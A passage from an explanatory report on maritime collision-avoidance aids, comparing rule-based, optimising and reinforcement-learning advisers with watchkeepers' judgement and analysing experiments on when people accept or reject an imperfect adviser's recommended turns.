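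K × |**v**|² × (safe distance / predicted distance)⁴ / time until then

where **v** is the relative velocity and K is a weight the designer sets. The powers can also be changed, but these are typical. Halving the predicted distance multiplies the cost by 16, while a danger twice as far in the future counts half as much. Squaring the relative speed makes the cost grow with the energy of a possible impact, which matters if the program has to choose between two collisions.

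Suppose the designer sets the safe distance at one mile for the northbound ship, and applies the COLREGs term when another ship is within two miles. If each turn is instantaneous and the ship keeps its speed, the main candidates are:

| Change of course | CPA (miles) | Northbound ship passes | What adds to the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° to port | 2.5 | Ahead | Course terms, at the higher rate for port |
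| 15° to port | 1.5 | Ahead | COLREGs and course terms |
| None | 0.6 | Ahead | Collision risk and COLREGs |
| 15° to starboard | 0.3 | Astern | Collision risk, COLREGs and course terms |
| 30° to starboard | 1.1 | Astern | Course terms |
| 45° to starboard | 1.9 | Astern | Course terms, more than for 30° |

The lowest-cost manoeuvre is a 30-degree turn to starboard, provided the weights on collision risk and the COLREGs are reasonably high. The expert system recommended the same turn because it had classified the encounter as a crossing, and its rule for crossings specified a turn to starboard. The optimiser does not classify the encounter, and selects this turn because its cost function penalises port turns more per degree than starboard turns, and larger turns more than smaller ones.

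A small change in the settings can reverse the direction of the turn. If the designer raises the safe distance to 1.5 miles, the 30-degree starboard turn incurs a collision cost. If that cost is high enough to rule it out, the best remaining candidates in the table are 45 degrees to starboard and 30 degrees to port. Johansen and colleagues make the cost of a course deviation proportional to the square of the angle, and 45² is 2.25 times 30². On that term alone, the program turns to starboard only if the designer has weighted port turns more than 2.25 times as heavily as starboard turns. Otherwise it turns to port and crosses the other ship's bow two and a half miles ahead. A watchkeeper would be unlikely to guess that the direction of the turn depended on this ratio.

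Johansen and colleagues found similar behaviour in their simulations. In one head-on encounter, the other ship was far enough to the side that the program treated the COLREGs as not applying. It turned its ship to port, which kept the ship nearer its route and away from a grounding hazard. In another encounter, with six ships crossing from starboard, the program turned its ship to port and passed in front of five of them. Johansen and colleagues point out that different tuning would have made the ship slow down or stop. They call the choice of settings critically important and say it involves economic, ethical and legal considerations as well as technical ones.

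An officer can therefore recognise the factors in an optimiser's decision more easily than the way it combines them. The output is easy to read, because "Thirty degrees to starboard, keep speed" is an order a watchkeeper could give, unlike the set of forces that Huang and colleagues described. The program would recalculate about 70 times during the nearly six minutes that the earlier example left for checking, but the variation terms make it less likely to switch manoeuvres for a small gain.

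Optimisers can also account for uncertainty about how other ships will move. When Johansen and colleagues added predictions in which each ship was one metre per second faster or slower, or three degrees off its expected direction, own ship stopped and let a group of crossing vessels pass, where it had previously steered between them. When they included the possibility that other ships would turn to starboard under the COLREGs, own ship slowed down and made one clear turn instead of several. Both results look more like good seamanship, but they came from testing candidate manoeuvres against more possible futures, not from a rule about caution or clarity.

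Johansen and colleagues considered the COLREGs' main elements suitable both for advising a crew and for controlling an unmanned ship. Their design sends its answer straight to the autopilot, and they tested it only in simulation. They had not yet dealt with narrow channels or traffic separation schemes, where SPES relied on local knowledge.

### Learned policies: choosing by expected reward

In reinforcement learning, a program controls a simulated ship, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually adjusts itself to collect more reward. It learns a policy, which assigns an action to each situation, so the designer does not write a list of manoeuvre rules or a formula for comparing planned tracks. Deep reinforcement learning stores the policy in a neural network.

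In *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, Waltz and Okhrin (2022) trained such a policy on a simulated 320-metre tanker. The network receives data of the kind AIS supplies and controls the rudder. It can handle any number of ships, whereas earlier designs often considered only the most dangerous one because a basic network accepts a fixed number of inputs. It also uses information from several moments, so a late or noisy report affects it less.

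Their network estimates a value, usually written Q(s, a), for each available action a in situation s. The value is the total reward the ship can expect if it takes that action now and the highest-valued action at every later step. During training, the program repeatedly adjusts the network to bring Q(s, a) closer to

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the situation that followed, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in that situation. The discount γ is slightly below one, so that later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. Over many adjustments, the penalty for a collision gradually lowers the value of the rudder commands that led towards it many steps earlier.

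The trained policy chooses the action with the highest value. To use invented values, the network might assign the northbound ship 6.2 for starboard rudder, 5.9 for rudder amidships and 5.1 for port, so the ship would begin turning to starboard. An officer could not tell from these values, or from real ones, whether starboard scored highest because of the COLREGs, the passing distance or the shorter route.

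The COLREGs influence the policy only through the reward. If the designer deducts points for crossing ahead of a ship on the starboard side, the network learns to assign lower values to actions that lead to it. The policy may then give way to the ship on its starboard side in every crossing it encountered in training, but an engineer still can't open the program and find a rule that says to do so.

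The policy may not contain a planned turn either. An officer decides to come 30 degrees to starboard and then orders it, whereas this network outputs one rudder command at a time, each based on the latest situation. The 30-degree turn may emerge only from the whole series of commands. To use the policy as an adviser, an engineer could run it forward in a simulator and display the resulting track. That track would forecast the policy's later commands, and it could change if another ship did something the simulator had not predicted.

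Waltz and Okhrin wanted a single system that turns AIS data into rudder commands, without the usual division into a planner and a separate controller. That makes sense for an automatic ship, since a separate controller may not follow a planned path exactly. In an advisory system, however, the division is useful because the planner passes the controller a course that an officer can also read.

Nobody can check a learned policy by reading its rules, so the evidence for it has to come from tests of its behaviour. Waltz and Okhrin tested theirs on single-ship encounters from all directions, on 18 standard multi-ship encounters known as the Imazu problems, and on encounters where several ships used the policy at once. They compared it with two conventional methods. The first treats the destination as attracting the ship and other vessels as repelling it, and the second rules out every velocity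 that would lead to a collision. They report that ships using their policy always reached their destinations, avoided collisions and obeyed the traffic rules.

Those are good results for a simulation, but the simulated sea had no wind, waves or current. Waltz and Okhrin acknowledge that moving learned behaviour from a simulator to a real ship remains an open problem. Passing a set of test encounters gives limited assurance about an encounter that differs from all of them. The same is true of an expert system, but an engineer can read its rules and work out what it would do.

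Mistakes are also harder to correct in a learned policy. If an expert system turns the wrong way, its designer can find the responsible rule and rewrite it. With an optimiser, the designer can see which cost term determined the manoeuvre, change its weight, and check what else the new weight affects. A learned policy usually needs a different reward or more training examples, and retraining can change its behaviour in encounters it previously handled well, so the designer has to repeat the old tests as well as the one it failed.

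## Where the machine's answer and the watchkeeper's answer part

Watchkeepers recognise the kind of encounter they are in, think of the manoeuvre that usually goes with it, and then watch what the other ship does. They don't compare 52 manoeuvres or estimate the long-run value of a rudder command, but they often choose the same turn as a program would. In the AIM study, the suggestions matched the navigators' own plans most of the time. Aylward and colleagues think this made sense because the rules alone were mostly enough for simple three-ship encounters. Disagreement is more likely in heavier traffic, near the boundary between two rules, or when the program and the watchkeeper expect the other ship to do different things.

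### How watchkeepers reason

Even people who know the rules can go wrong when classifying an encounter. Heffernan and O'Mahony (2025), in *A comparison study of senior and junior deck officers’ interpretations*, had six newly qualified officers and six Master Mariners (officers with the highest seagoing qualification) think aloud through three encounters. The first was close to the boundary between overtaking and crossing, and the researchers deliberately left out the details that would settle which it was. Nine of the twelve saw that it could be either. The other three chose one and kept to it without asking for more information.

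Experience mattered more in the second encounter, which was based on a real collision and included a fishing fleet. All the Master Mariners made sound decisions, while the new officers tended to apply one rule to one ship. One new officer could not decide between keeping clear of the fishing vessels and holding course because of a crossing ship. A Master Mariner dealt with both by slowing down, which let the crossing ship pass ahead and still allowed a turn to starboard later. All twelve officers had trained at the same college, so the study is better evidence of the ways junior and senior officers differ than of how common those differences are.

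Experienced officers may also know what to do before they can say why. In the third encounter, a bulk carrier was disembarking its pilot and couldn't manoeuvre freely, so a nearby pilot cutter had to keep clear. Only two participants, both experienced, worked this out. Several others sensed that the cutter should have kept clear but couldn't explain it, and one senior officer later said he had known it instinctively. A watchkeeper like this could be right to reject a program's advice but unable to explain why.

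Officers who know the rules don't always follow them. In *Why do ships ‘zig’ when they should have ‘zagged’?* (2023), Window, who heads the Nautical Institute's training academy, describes putting pairs of qualified officers on a simulated bridge with equal authority and forbidding them to communicate. Both had the same instruments and instructions to obey the COLREGs. In 22 of 26 runs, one officer countermanded or cancelled the other's action, and some pushed their colleague away from the controls. Only one pair achieved the available one-mile CPA. Afterwards, every officer scored full marks on the relevant rules in a multiple-choice test. Yet some had turned to port against Rule 17, and one explained that it was "easier to slide to port to give everyone room".

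The 22 runs show that two people with the same data and similar training can choose incompatible manoeuvres, so some disagreement with a machine is to be expected even if its reasoning is as good as a colleague's. The runs don't show how often officers would clash at sea, because no real bridge has two commanders who don't speak to each other.

Much of a watchkeeper's reasoning goes into predicting what the other ship will do. Chauvin, Clostermann and Hoc (2008), in *Situation Awareness and the Decision-Making Process in a Dynamic Situation*, put trainee officers into an ambiguous simulated encounter. The trainees' decisions depended mainly on how they interpreted the rules and what they thought the other ship intended, and less on how well they had perceived the scene. They fell into four groups, which differed in when they turned, which way, what they expected of the other ship, and whether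 they referred to the rules. Of the trainees, 55% manoeuvred against the rules, and 34% did so unsafely.

Officers sometimes use the radio to check their predictions of what another ship will do. Bailey, Winchester and Ellis (2025), in *What is your intention?*, analysed 1,431 ship-to-ship conversations that researchers noted down at Dover between 2004 and 2007. Callers most often wanted reassurance that the other ship would do what the rules required. One stand-on officer was told that the other ship was about to turn, and replied that a passing distance of 0.3 miles was not enough. People call when they are worried, so there is probably less doubt in an ordinary encounter than in these conversations.

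Some officers act on their doubts without calling. *Rule following behaviour in collision avoidance* (Belcher, 2007) draws on 24 hours of radar records from the Dover Strait and later observation of officers on board. The officers did not trust the other ship to keep clear, and believed that strict compliance with the COLREGs would make the risk of collision unacceptably high. So they manoeuvred on their own initiative, against the rules, while the authorities watched on radar.

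Watchkeepers call the rest of their judgement seamanship, and much of it is tacit knowledge, which people can use but struggle to put into words. The navigators in the AIM study defined seamanship in different ways, but commonly included a good overview of the traffic and of how their own actions would affect other ships. In an example from Bailey and colleagues, an overtaking ship with a third vessel close on its starboard side asked the ship ahead to turn a couple of degrees to port. The officer on the ship ahead had the right to hold course, but agreed and stated the new heading.

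Dreyer (2023), in *Safe Vessel Operations*, found a similar reliance on context when he asked eight Norwegian navigators what the COLREGs mean by a "safe speed". They mostly described a speed at which they felt in control. Legal scholars have called visibility the most important factor, but the navigators would not rank the factors, because each one depended on the ship, the waters and the traffic. Some doubted that anyone could draw a general flowchart for choosing a safe speed.

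All the AIM participants said that no algorithm could have seamanship. That seems too strong, because Johansen and colleagues' optimiser made a single clear turn once it allowed for other ships turning. But the participants were right about AIM, which calculated only its own ship's encounters, not those between other ships.

### How people trade safety, efficiency and rules

Wickens, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Nautical Collision Avoidance*, measured how people balance these goals. 87 participants, recruited through Amazon's online job marketplace Mechanical Turk, steered a slow-responding simulated ship past a cargo ship. They earned rewards for efficiency and lost them for collisions or close passes. The cargo ship kept a straight track in the first experiment and sometimes turned without warning in the second.

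The participants had few collisions, but they had more when they started on a collision path. They sometimes crossed ahead of the cargo ship, against their instructions. They preferred changing speed to changing course, and did worse when the cargo ship might turn.

None of this shows directly what watchkeepers do, since the participants were not trained navigators. Wickens and colleagues mention no penalty for breaking the rules, so the scoring may have encouraged people to cross ahead, much as an optimiser would if it gave the COLREGs too little weight. The preference for changing speed may not carry over to sea, because the navigators Dreyer interviewed treated full speed as normal and said that on passenger ferries they reduced it only a couple of times a year. The harm done by uncertainty seems more likely to apply at sea, because trained officers also put a lot of effort into working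 out what the other ship will do.

### One encounter worked through

Suppose two power-driven ships meet in clear weather and open water. Own ship steers 000° (north) at 12 knots. The other ship, the target, is 4.5 miles east and 4.0 miles north of own ship and steers 270° (west) at 12 knots. Own ship has the target to starboard, so it must give way under Rule 15.

The calculations below were done for this report and assume instant turns and constant speeds. They use the CPA formula from the first section, with vectors written as (east, north). The relative position **r** is (4.5, 4.0), and **v** is the target's velocity minus own ship's.

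1. **No action.** **v** is (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12), so **r**·**v** is −102 and |**v**|² is 288. TCPA is 102/288 = 0.354 hours, or 21 minutes. The target is then at (0.25, −0.25), which makes the CPA 0.35 miles. Own ship has crossed ahead.
2. **Own ship turns 30° to port, to 330°.** Its velocity becomes (−6, 10.39), so **v** is (−6, −10.39), **r**·**v** is −68.6 and |**v**|² is 144. TCPA is 0.476 hours, or 29 minutes. The target is then at (1.64, −0.95), and the CPA is 1.90 miles, with own ship again passing ahead.
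3. **Own ship turns 30° to starboard, to 030°.** Its velocity becomes (6, 10.39), so **v** is (−18, −10.39), **r**·**v** is −122.6 and |**v**|² is 432. TCPA is 0.284 hours, or 17 minutes. The target is then at (−0.61, 1.05), and the CPA is 1.21 miles, with own ship passing astern.

A machine that maximises CPA turns to port, because that gives a CPA of 1.90 rather than 1.21. The first of two experiments in *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020) tested an aid like this, which recommended whichever turn produced the greatest separation. A watchkeeper following Rule 15 turns to starboard and accepts the smaller distance so as to pass behind the target. Salter also considers it good seamanship to avoid passing ahead if there is enough sea room.

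Now suppose the target's watchkeeper has lost patience and turns 30° to starboard, to 300°, at the same moment. The target's velocity becomes (−10.39, 6).

4. **Own ship has turned to port.** **v** is (−4.39, −4.39). This points in the same direction as in step 1, so the CPA is 0.35 miles again.
5. **Own ship has turned to starboard.** **v** is (−16.39, −4.39), **r**·**v** is −91.3 and |**v**|² is 288. TCPA is 0.317 hours, or 19 minutes. The target is then at (−0.70, 2.61), and the CPA is 2.70 miles.

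The same method gives the remaining combinations, including a turn to port by the target:

| Own ship | CPA if target holds course (miles) | CPA if target turns 30° to starboard (miles) | CPA if target turns 30° to port (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds course | 0.35 | 1.21 | 1.90 |
| Turns 30° to port | 1.90 | 0.35 | 3.31 |
| Turns 30° to starboard | 1.21 | 2.70 | 0.35 |

Whatever own ship does, one of the target's three actions brings the two ships within 0.35 miles of each other, so geometry alone can't show which turn is safer. The starboard turn is better because of what the rules lead each ship's officer to expect from the other. Under Rule 17 the target should at first hold its course and then avoid turning to port, so the action in the last column is the least likely. Dreyer describes collision avoidance as a game of coordination, in which officers on different ships must independently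 choose actions that fit together.

However, the machine's turn leaves plenty of time for another manoeuvre if both ships turn as in step 4, because they close at only 6 knots and have 58 minutes before the closest approach. But own ship must still give way, and its first turn hasn't increased the passing distance. If own ship turns to starboard and the target turns to port, they close at 23 knots and have less than 16 minutes. The watchkeeper's choice is better only if the target's watchkeeper is unlikely to break Rule 17.

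### Different data

A small error in the data can create or hide a disagreement between the machine and the watchkeeper. If the target in the worked encounter is really making 14 knots and holds its course, own ship's CPA is 1.13 miles after a port turn and 1.47 after a starboard turn. The machine would then turn to starboard, as the watchkeeper would. If the target's speed were reported two knots too low, the machine would recommend port.

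A watchkeeper can fail to notice another ship. On 17 October 2006, the watchkeeper of the ferry *Maersk Dover* learned of the tanker *Apollonia* only when a pilot aboard the tanker radioed to say that the ferry was passing too close. The ships were then 1.9 miles apart, according to the official British accident report, *Close-quarters situation between ro-ro passenger ferry Maersk Dover, crude carrier Apollonia* (2007). A program with a working radar or AIS feed would probably have listed the tanker much earlier.

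Watchkeepers can also misread a correct number. Steamship Mutual, a marine insurer, describes a case in which the officers of a ship carrying nearly 1,700 passengers planned to turn to port, behind a container ship and ahead of a car carrier. They didn't know how to use the trial manoeuvre properly. Neither the master nor the second officer realised that the CPA and TCPA on the display were for their present course, not the one they were about to take.

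The machine is more likely to be right about the arithmetic and about the presence of a ship its sensors are tracking. The watchkeeper is more likely to be right about a boat the sensors have missed, or when the view from the window contradicts an AIS report. Such disagreements are often the easiest to settle, because the watchkeeper can compare the target's position, course and speed on the two displays.

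### Different goals

A machine can calculate correctly and still be designed for the wrong goal, like the one in the worked encounter, which leaves out the rules. In that case the watchkeeper is more likely to be right. Wickens and colleagues added efficiency and procedure to the factors their aid considered in their second experiment. The watchkeeper has less of an advantage over a machine that gives the rules sensible weight.

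Watchkeepers have other goals too. Some of the navigators Dreyer interviewed said that passenger schedules pressured them to sail at speeds they considered unsafe. The officers in Window's exercise seem to have looked for any acceptable action, which he calls satisficing. If the watchkeeper prefers a turn because it is convenient and the machine recommends the one the rules require, the machine is more likely to be right.

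Aylward and colleagues cite accident data in which 56% of collisions were attributed to violations of the COLREGs. This supports giving the rules considerable weight, but it doesn't show how much breaking them raises the risk of a collision. Estimating that also requires knowing how often ships break the rules and pass safely, which may be quite often in the Dover Strait.

Slowing down is a harder case. A machine may treat a lower speed as safer because it leaves more time, but Dreyer's navigators pointed out that wind and current also affect a slower ship more. Some fast ferries steer much better at 10 to 12 knots than at the 5-knot limit in certain Norwegian ports. Unless the machine has a good model of how its ship handles at low speed, the watchkeeper is more likely to be right about how much to slow down.

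### Different predictions of the other ship

A watchkeeper who has information that the machine lacks is more likely to predict correctly what the other ship will do. In one of the radio conversations, two ships were meeting head-on and one officer proposed that they pass starboard to starboard. The other objected because the rules call for passing port to port, but agreed after hearing that a small ship was in the way. A program without access to the radio would still have expected the other ship to make the usual turn to starboard, and might have recommended a starboard turn that broke the agreement.

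The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency advises against using radio to avoid collisions because officers may call the wrong ship, misunderstand what they have agreed, or lose time talking. Bailey and colleagues found examples of all three.

A watchkeeper who has no specific information about the other ship loses most of their advantage over the machine. A straight-line prediction, like the trial manoeuvre's, is a sensible starting point for a stand-on vessel. General distrust of other ships is a common but weaker basis for prediction. Belcher found that officers acted on it. They may have been right about the traffic they knew, but checking would require counting how often the ships they distrusted kept clear. Distrust can also cause what officers fear, as when an impatient stand-on vessel turns just as the give-way vessel does.

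### Different readings of a vague rule

Masters disagree about what the rules require in a given scenario. While helping to program an automatic system called MAXCMAS, Salter sent scenarios to colleagues, collected their answers, and sent these back so that the group could agree on an action. When he tried to tabulate which rules take priority, mariners read the table so differently that he doubted one version would suit everyone.

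When a rule depends on something measurable, the machine is more likely to apply it correctly. If its data are good, it can compare a bearing with the 22.5-degree limit for overtaking more exactly than a person can by eye. A visibility reading could also have helped Window's officers, who all used the rules for ships in sight of each other. Rule 19 applied instead, because they could see only three miles and the other ship was farther away.

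The machine uses a "safe distance" chosen by its designer. This makes it consistent, but the distance may be wrong for a particular ship or channel. In those cases an experienced watchkeeper is more likely to be right, especially with several ships nearby. This is less certain for a new officer, who may fix on one rule as simple expert systems do. If the watchkeeper wants 1.5 miles and the machine is set to one mile, both distances may be within the rules.

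Even experienced people can miss a special case that a programmer could encode. In Heffernan and O'Mahony's third encounter, the bulk carrier was not showing the lights and shapes of a ship restricted in its ability to manoeuvre. The Dutch Safety Board held that it was restricted anyway, because it was transferring a person. Ten of the twelve officers missed this. A program that relied on the signals would miss it too, but one that recognised a pilot transfer could get it right.

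### Different timing

Sometimes the machine and the watchkeeper agree on the turn but not on when to make it. According to *Declarative ship arenas under favourable conditions*, the distance at which a navigator takes action is mostly subjective and can depend on experience at sea. In runs alongside MAXCMAS, people tended to alter course earlier than it did, although an engineer could change this by adjusting its TCPA limit. Salter thinks that most mariners on a ship of about 200 metres would turn at least 12 minutes before the closest approach, which lets them use less rudder.

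In the worked encounter, own ship reaches that point after a little over nine minutes, when the ships are 3.4 miles apart. A 30-degree turn to starboard would then give a CPA of only 0.54 miles, whereas the same turn at the start would have given 1.21 miles. A turn of about 47 degrees would give one mile, and 60 degrees would give 1.39. For a give-way vessel with enough sea room, whoever wants to turn earlier is therefore more likely to be right, and at sea this has often been the watchkeeper. But officers sometimes act far too late, so a machine's early warning deserves attention even from someone who disagrees with the recommended turn.

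For a stand-on vessel, however, an early turn can break Rule 17. MAXCMAS waits until half its set limit has passed before it makes a large turn or stops for a ship that is failing to give way. A machine that waits like this is more likely to be right than an officer who turns early out of general distrust, unless the officer has good evidence that the other ship won't act.

The stage of the encounter may matter more than whether a person or a machine is in control. Gil, Poczęta and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Using Fuzzy Grey Cognitive Maps in Manned and Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, divided an encounter into four stages: detecting the danger, monitoring it, planning a manoeuvre and carrying it out. They asked seafarers and researchers how much nine factors affected success at each stage, on crewed and autonomous ships. The answers differed more between stages than between the two kinds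 of ship. These are expert opinions rather than measurements, and autonomous ships were still prototypes at the time.

The trade magazine Professional Mariner notes that Rules 2(b), 17 and 19 do not specify a manoeuvre for ships in extremis, when a collision is imminent. A machine can compare many turns and speeds in seconds, so it might have the advantage over a watchkeeper if it has an accurate model of how its own ship turns. Its answer would still depend on a prediction of what the other ship will do, and that ship's watchkeeper may be just as alarmed.

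## What people do when the advice contradicts them

A watchkeeper whose advisory system proposes an unexpected turn can follow the advice, keep to the original plan or look at the encounter again. Psychologists at Colorado State University counted how often students followed an imperfect adviser in a simple computer task. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology put navigators on a simulated bridge with Wärtsilä's AIM and interviewed them afterwards. The student experiments have better measurements, but the Chalmers trials are much closer to real navigation.

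### Advice that breaks a rule

The Colorado State students steered a ship on a screen while another ship approached from the right (starboard). They first learned simplified crossing rules, which required them to keep clear by passing behind the other ship, usually by turning right. An adviser called Caskade then recommended a direction, and the student decided whether to follow it.

In the 2020 study by Wickens and colleagues, the first version of Caskade maximised separation regardless of the rules, so it could recommend crossing the other ship's bow. Participants relied on it heavily but not completely. They were more willing to follow advice that agreed with the rules, even when the recommended turn left less room between the ships.

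In that study, participants followed 71% of the advice, although 87% of it was right (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025, *Transparent systems, opaque results*). They accepted 89% of the recommendations to turn right and 63% of those to turn left. The ships passed more than twice as far apart when participants followed the advice as when they rejected it, so keeping to the rule against the advice brought the ships closer together.

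Pharmer and colleagues then tested whether people would accept rule-breaking advice more readily if they knew the adviser had taken the rules into account. In their first experiment, 72 psychology students each worked through 40 encounters online. Caskade gave its advice after 16 seconds, and the student had eight seconds to pause the encounter and choose a turn of 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. Students couldn't change speed or correct the turn later. After six more seconds they saw a score that combined passing distance, efficiency and compliance with the rules.

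Caskade used the same three factors. It gave each possible turn a penalty from zero to one for each factor, added the penalties and recommended the turn with the lower total. If a left turn received the full penalty for breaking the rules, Caskade would recommend it only when the right turn's combined penalty for distance and efficiency was more than one point higher. The researchers told the students which factors Caskade weighed, but not the formula. They also said that it was reliable but not perfect. Of its 32 recommendations to turn, 28 were correct (87.5%) and four were in the wrong direction. In the other eight encounters it correctly advised staying on course.

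When the advice to turn was right, the students responded as follows:

| | Caskade recommends left | Caskade recommends right |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 61% | 82% |
| Average miss distance if accepted (pixels) | 50.9 | 63.2 |
| Average miss distance if rejected (pixels) | 42.7 | 24.3 |

Rejecting sound advice reduced the miss distance (how far apart the ships passed) by 62% when the advice was to turn right, but by only 16% when it was to turn left. The students therefore rejected Caskade's advice most often when doing so reduced miss distance least. They may have been sensibly weighing the rule against a small gain in distance, or they may just have preferred turning right.

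Students in the new experiment accepted 68% of the wrong advice and 72% of the right advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. People in the 2020 study had accepted 85% of the wrong advice. The fall to 68% is encouraging, but each student saw only four wrong recommendations.

### Did the explanation make the difference?

Pharmer and colleagues conclude that it did, because acceptance of left-turn advice rose from 48% in the 2020 study to 61%. But their introduction gives the earlier figure as 63%, and if that is the right comparison, acceptance fell by two percentage points. They also give the 2020 study's overall acceptance as both 71% and 66%, so the increase to 72% is either one percentage point or six.

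The 2020 study contained two experiments, and the conflicting figures may come from different ones. Wickens and colleagues had already added efficiency and the rules to the algorithm in the second experiment, but the 2025 paper presents the rules as new, so it isn't clear which earlier version of Caskade the new one should be compared with.

Even if 48% is correct, the studies being compared used different groups of students and differed in more than the explanation. An adviser that takes the rules into account gives different advice, which people might find more acceptable even without an explanation. The incentives also changed, according to the first report of the experiment, *Effect of Procedural Elements on Trust and Compliance with an Imperfect Decision Aid* (Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues, 2021). A cleaner test would give two groups the same adviser and the same scoring, and tell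 only one group that the adviser weighs the rules.

The effect on safety is equally uncertain. In their results, Pharmer and colleagues say that students passed at safer distances than in 2020, and point to the larger miss distances when students rejected advice. In the general discussion, however, they say that miss distances were equivalent and that the predicted improvement was not confirmed. They suggest that Caskade was only slightly better than an unaided person, so following it more often would gain little.

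The students also turned in about a quarter of the encounters where Caskade correctly told them to stay on course. Those who turned passed about twice as far from the other ship as those who accepted the advice (68.9 pixels against 32.9), but less efficiently. The watchkeeper of a real give-way vessel might reasonably accept lower efficiency for the extra distance. Counting every departure from the advice as a mistake assumes that the adviser strikes the correct balance between distance, efficiency and rules.

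### Confidence ratings

People might make better use of an adviser if it indicated when it was likely to be wrong. In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed 56 new students the same recommendations from Caskade. About half of the students also saw a percentage next to each recommendation, representing Caskade's confidence in it.

This time only 24 of the 32 recommendations to turn were right. The researchers made errors more common in difficult encounters, which they defined as those where the ships would pass very close if nobody manoeuvred. In such an encounter it is hard to see which turn gives more room. The ratings followed the difficulty:

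| Difficulty | Recommendations to turn | Actually right | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 100% | 75–80% |
| Moderate | 11 | 73% | 70–74% |
| Difficult | 12 | 59% | 65–69% |

The ratings made no detectable difference. Students who saw them accepted 75.3% of the recommendations to turn, and those who didn't accepted 72.2%. When the advice was right, the rates were 76.2% and 74.5%. When it was wrong, they were 60.6% and 51.3%, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. Ratings did not significantly change miss distance or trust either. *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) had reported the same result from the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

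This is weak evidence against confidence ratings in general, because these ratings understated how much Caskade's accuracy varied. Caskade was right 41 percentage points more often in easy encounters than in difficult ones, but its stated confidence differed by at most 15 points. A student who saw 67% and then 76% had little reason to treat the two recommendations differently, so ratings of 59% and 100% would have been a stronger test.

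A percentage also doesn't explain why the advice might be wrong. Patton, Wickens, Smith and colleagues tested explanations in a related experiment, reported in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*. They gave participants an aid that highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile, and told half of them why it had picked that ship. People often followed the aid, and were quicker and more accurate when they did, but the explanation had limited effects on every measure. Finding a hostile ship is a different task from choosing a turn, however. Other researchers have tested displays that add the system's reasoning in layers.

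Students accepted 80.6% of Caskade's recommendations in easy encounters, 73.4% in moderate ones and 64.3% in difficult ones, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected them to rely on it more when a problem was hard. The researchers think the students trusted Caskade less in difficult encounters because they noticed from their scores that it made more errors there. They think the students may also have overrated their own ability. A simpler possible explanation is that when two turns look almost equally good, a person's own choice is close to a guess, and guesses will often differ from the advice.

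When Caskade's advice was wrong, students who followed it passed 56 to 58 pixels from the other ship, while those who rejected it passed about 21 pixels away. Wrong advice should have had the opposite effect. The published table may have the two rows swapped, which would also fit the paper's other averages better, but Pharmer and colleagues don't comment on it. Until someone explains these distances, the acceptance rates are the more useful result.

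### When a human check helps

The calculation below, which is not in the paper by Pharmer and colleagues, uses the acceptance rates to test whether the students made better decisions than the adviser by checking its advice. It assumes there are only two choices, so rejecting the advice means turning the opposite way.

Suppose the advice is right with probability p. A person accepts it at rate a when it is right and at rate b when it is wrong. They end up making the right turn if they accept right advice or reject wrong advice, which happens with probability

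p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

An automatic system that carries out the same advice without asking makes the right turn with probability p. The human check therefore improves the result only if

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b) > p

Subtracting p × a from both sides gives (1 − p) × (1 − b) > p × (1 − a), and so

(1 − b) / (1 − a) > p / (1 − p)

The left side is the rate at which the person rejects wrong advice, divided by the rate at which they reject right advice. The right side is the odds that the advice is right. If the adviser is right seven times for every time it is wrong, as in the first experiment, the person has to reject wrong advice at more than seven times the rate at which they reject right advice.

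The students fell far short of this. They rejected 32% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, a ratio of about 1.1. An automatic system following all 32 recommendations to turn would have made 28 correct turns. A typical student checking those recommendations would have corrected 1.3 of the four errors but replaced 7.8 correct turns with wrong ones, leaving about 21 correct turns.

| | Advice right | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Ratio reached | Ratio needed |
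|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 87.5% | 72% | 68% | 1.1 | 7 |
| Experiment 2 | 75% | 75.3% | 56.6% | 1.8 | 3 |

The students in the second experiment accepted right advice significantly more often than wrong advice, but they would still have made the right turn only about 67% of the time, compared with 75% for an automatic system. The paper reports that they accepted 45.9% of wrong left-turn advice and 53.8% of wrong right-turn advice, which can't average to the overall figure of 56.6%. But even the lowest of these figures gives a ratio of only 2.2.

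Better advisers are harder to improve on. The next table shows how quickly the requirement rises.

| Advice right | Ratio needed | Right advice a person can reject before the check must do harm | Wrong advice they must catch if they reject 5% of right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 33% | 15% |
| 87.5% | 7 | 14% | 35% |
| 95% | 19 | 5.3% | 95% |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0% | Impossible |

In the first experiment the students rejected 28% of the correct advice. Even if they had caught every error, rejecting more than 14% would have made them do worse than an automatic system. Anyone relying on a human check therefore has to worry about needless rejections as well as blind acceptance.

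By the same formula, checking the advice in the difficult encounters of the second experiment, where 59% of it was right, would have helped if the ratio was above about 1.4. In the easy encounters all the advice was right, so checking could only do harm. Confidence ratings could therefore be useful if they showed people which encounters were difficult, so that they were sceptical only in those.

This does not mean that a ship should act without asking its watchkeeper. The students saw the same picture as the adviser and had no instruments of their own. A watchkeeper may see a fishing boat that is missing from the system's data, and would then have good reason to reject a turn towards it. Suppose a watchkeeper rejected 60% of wrong advice and only 5% of right advice, a ratio of 12. Together, the watchkeeper and an adviser that is right 87.5% of the time would choose correctly about 91% of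 the time.

The two mistakes may also do unequal harm. If accepting wrong advice does C times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the ratio needed is divided by C. The students' check in the first experiment would then be worthwhile if C were more than about six. A watchkeeper who turns 45 degrees after rejecting a good 30-degree turn to starboard loses a little time, but accepting a turn into an undetected ship may lose the vessel. Rejecting good advice can be just as dangerous, though, if the watchkeeper turns the other way or spends the remaining minutes deciding.

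### Trust and acceptance

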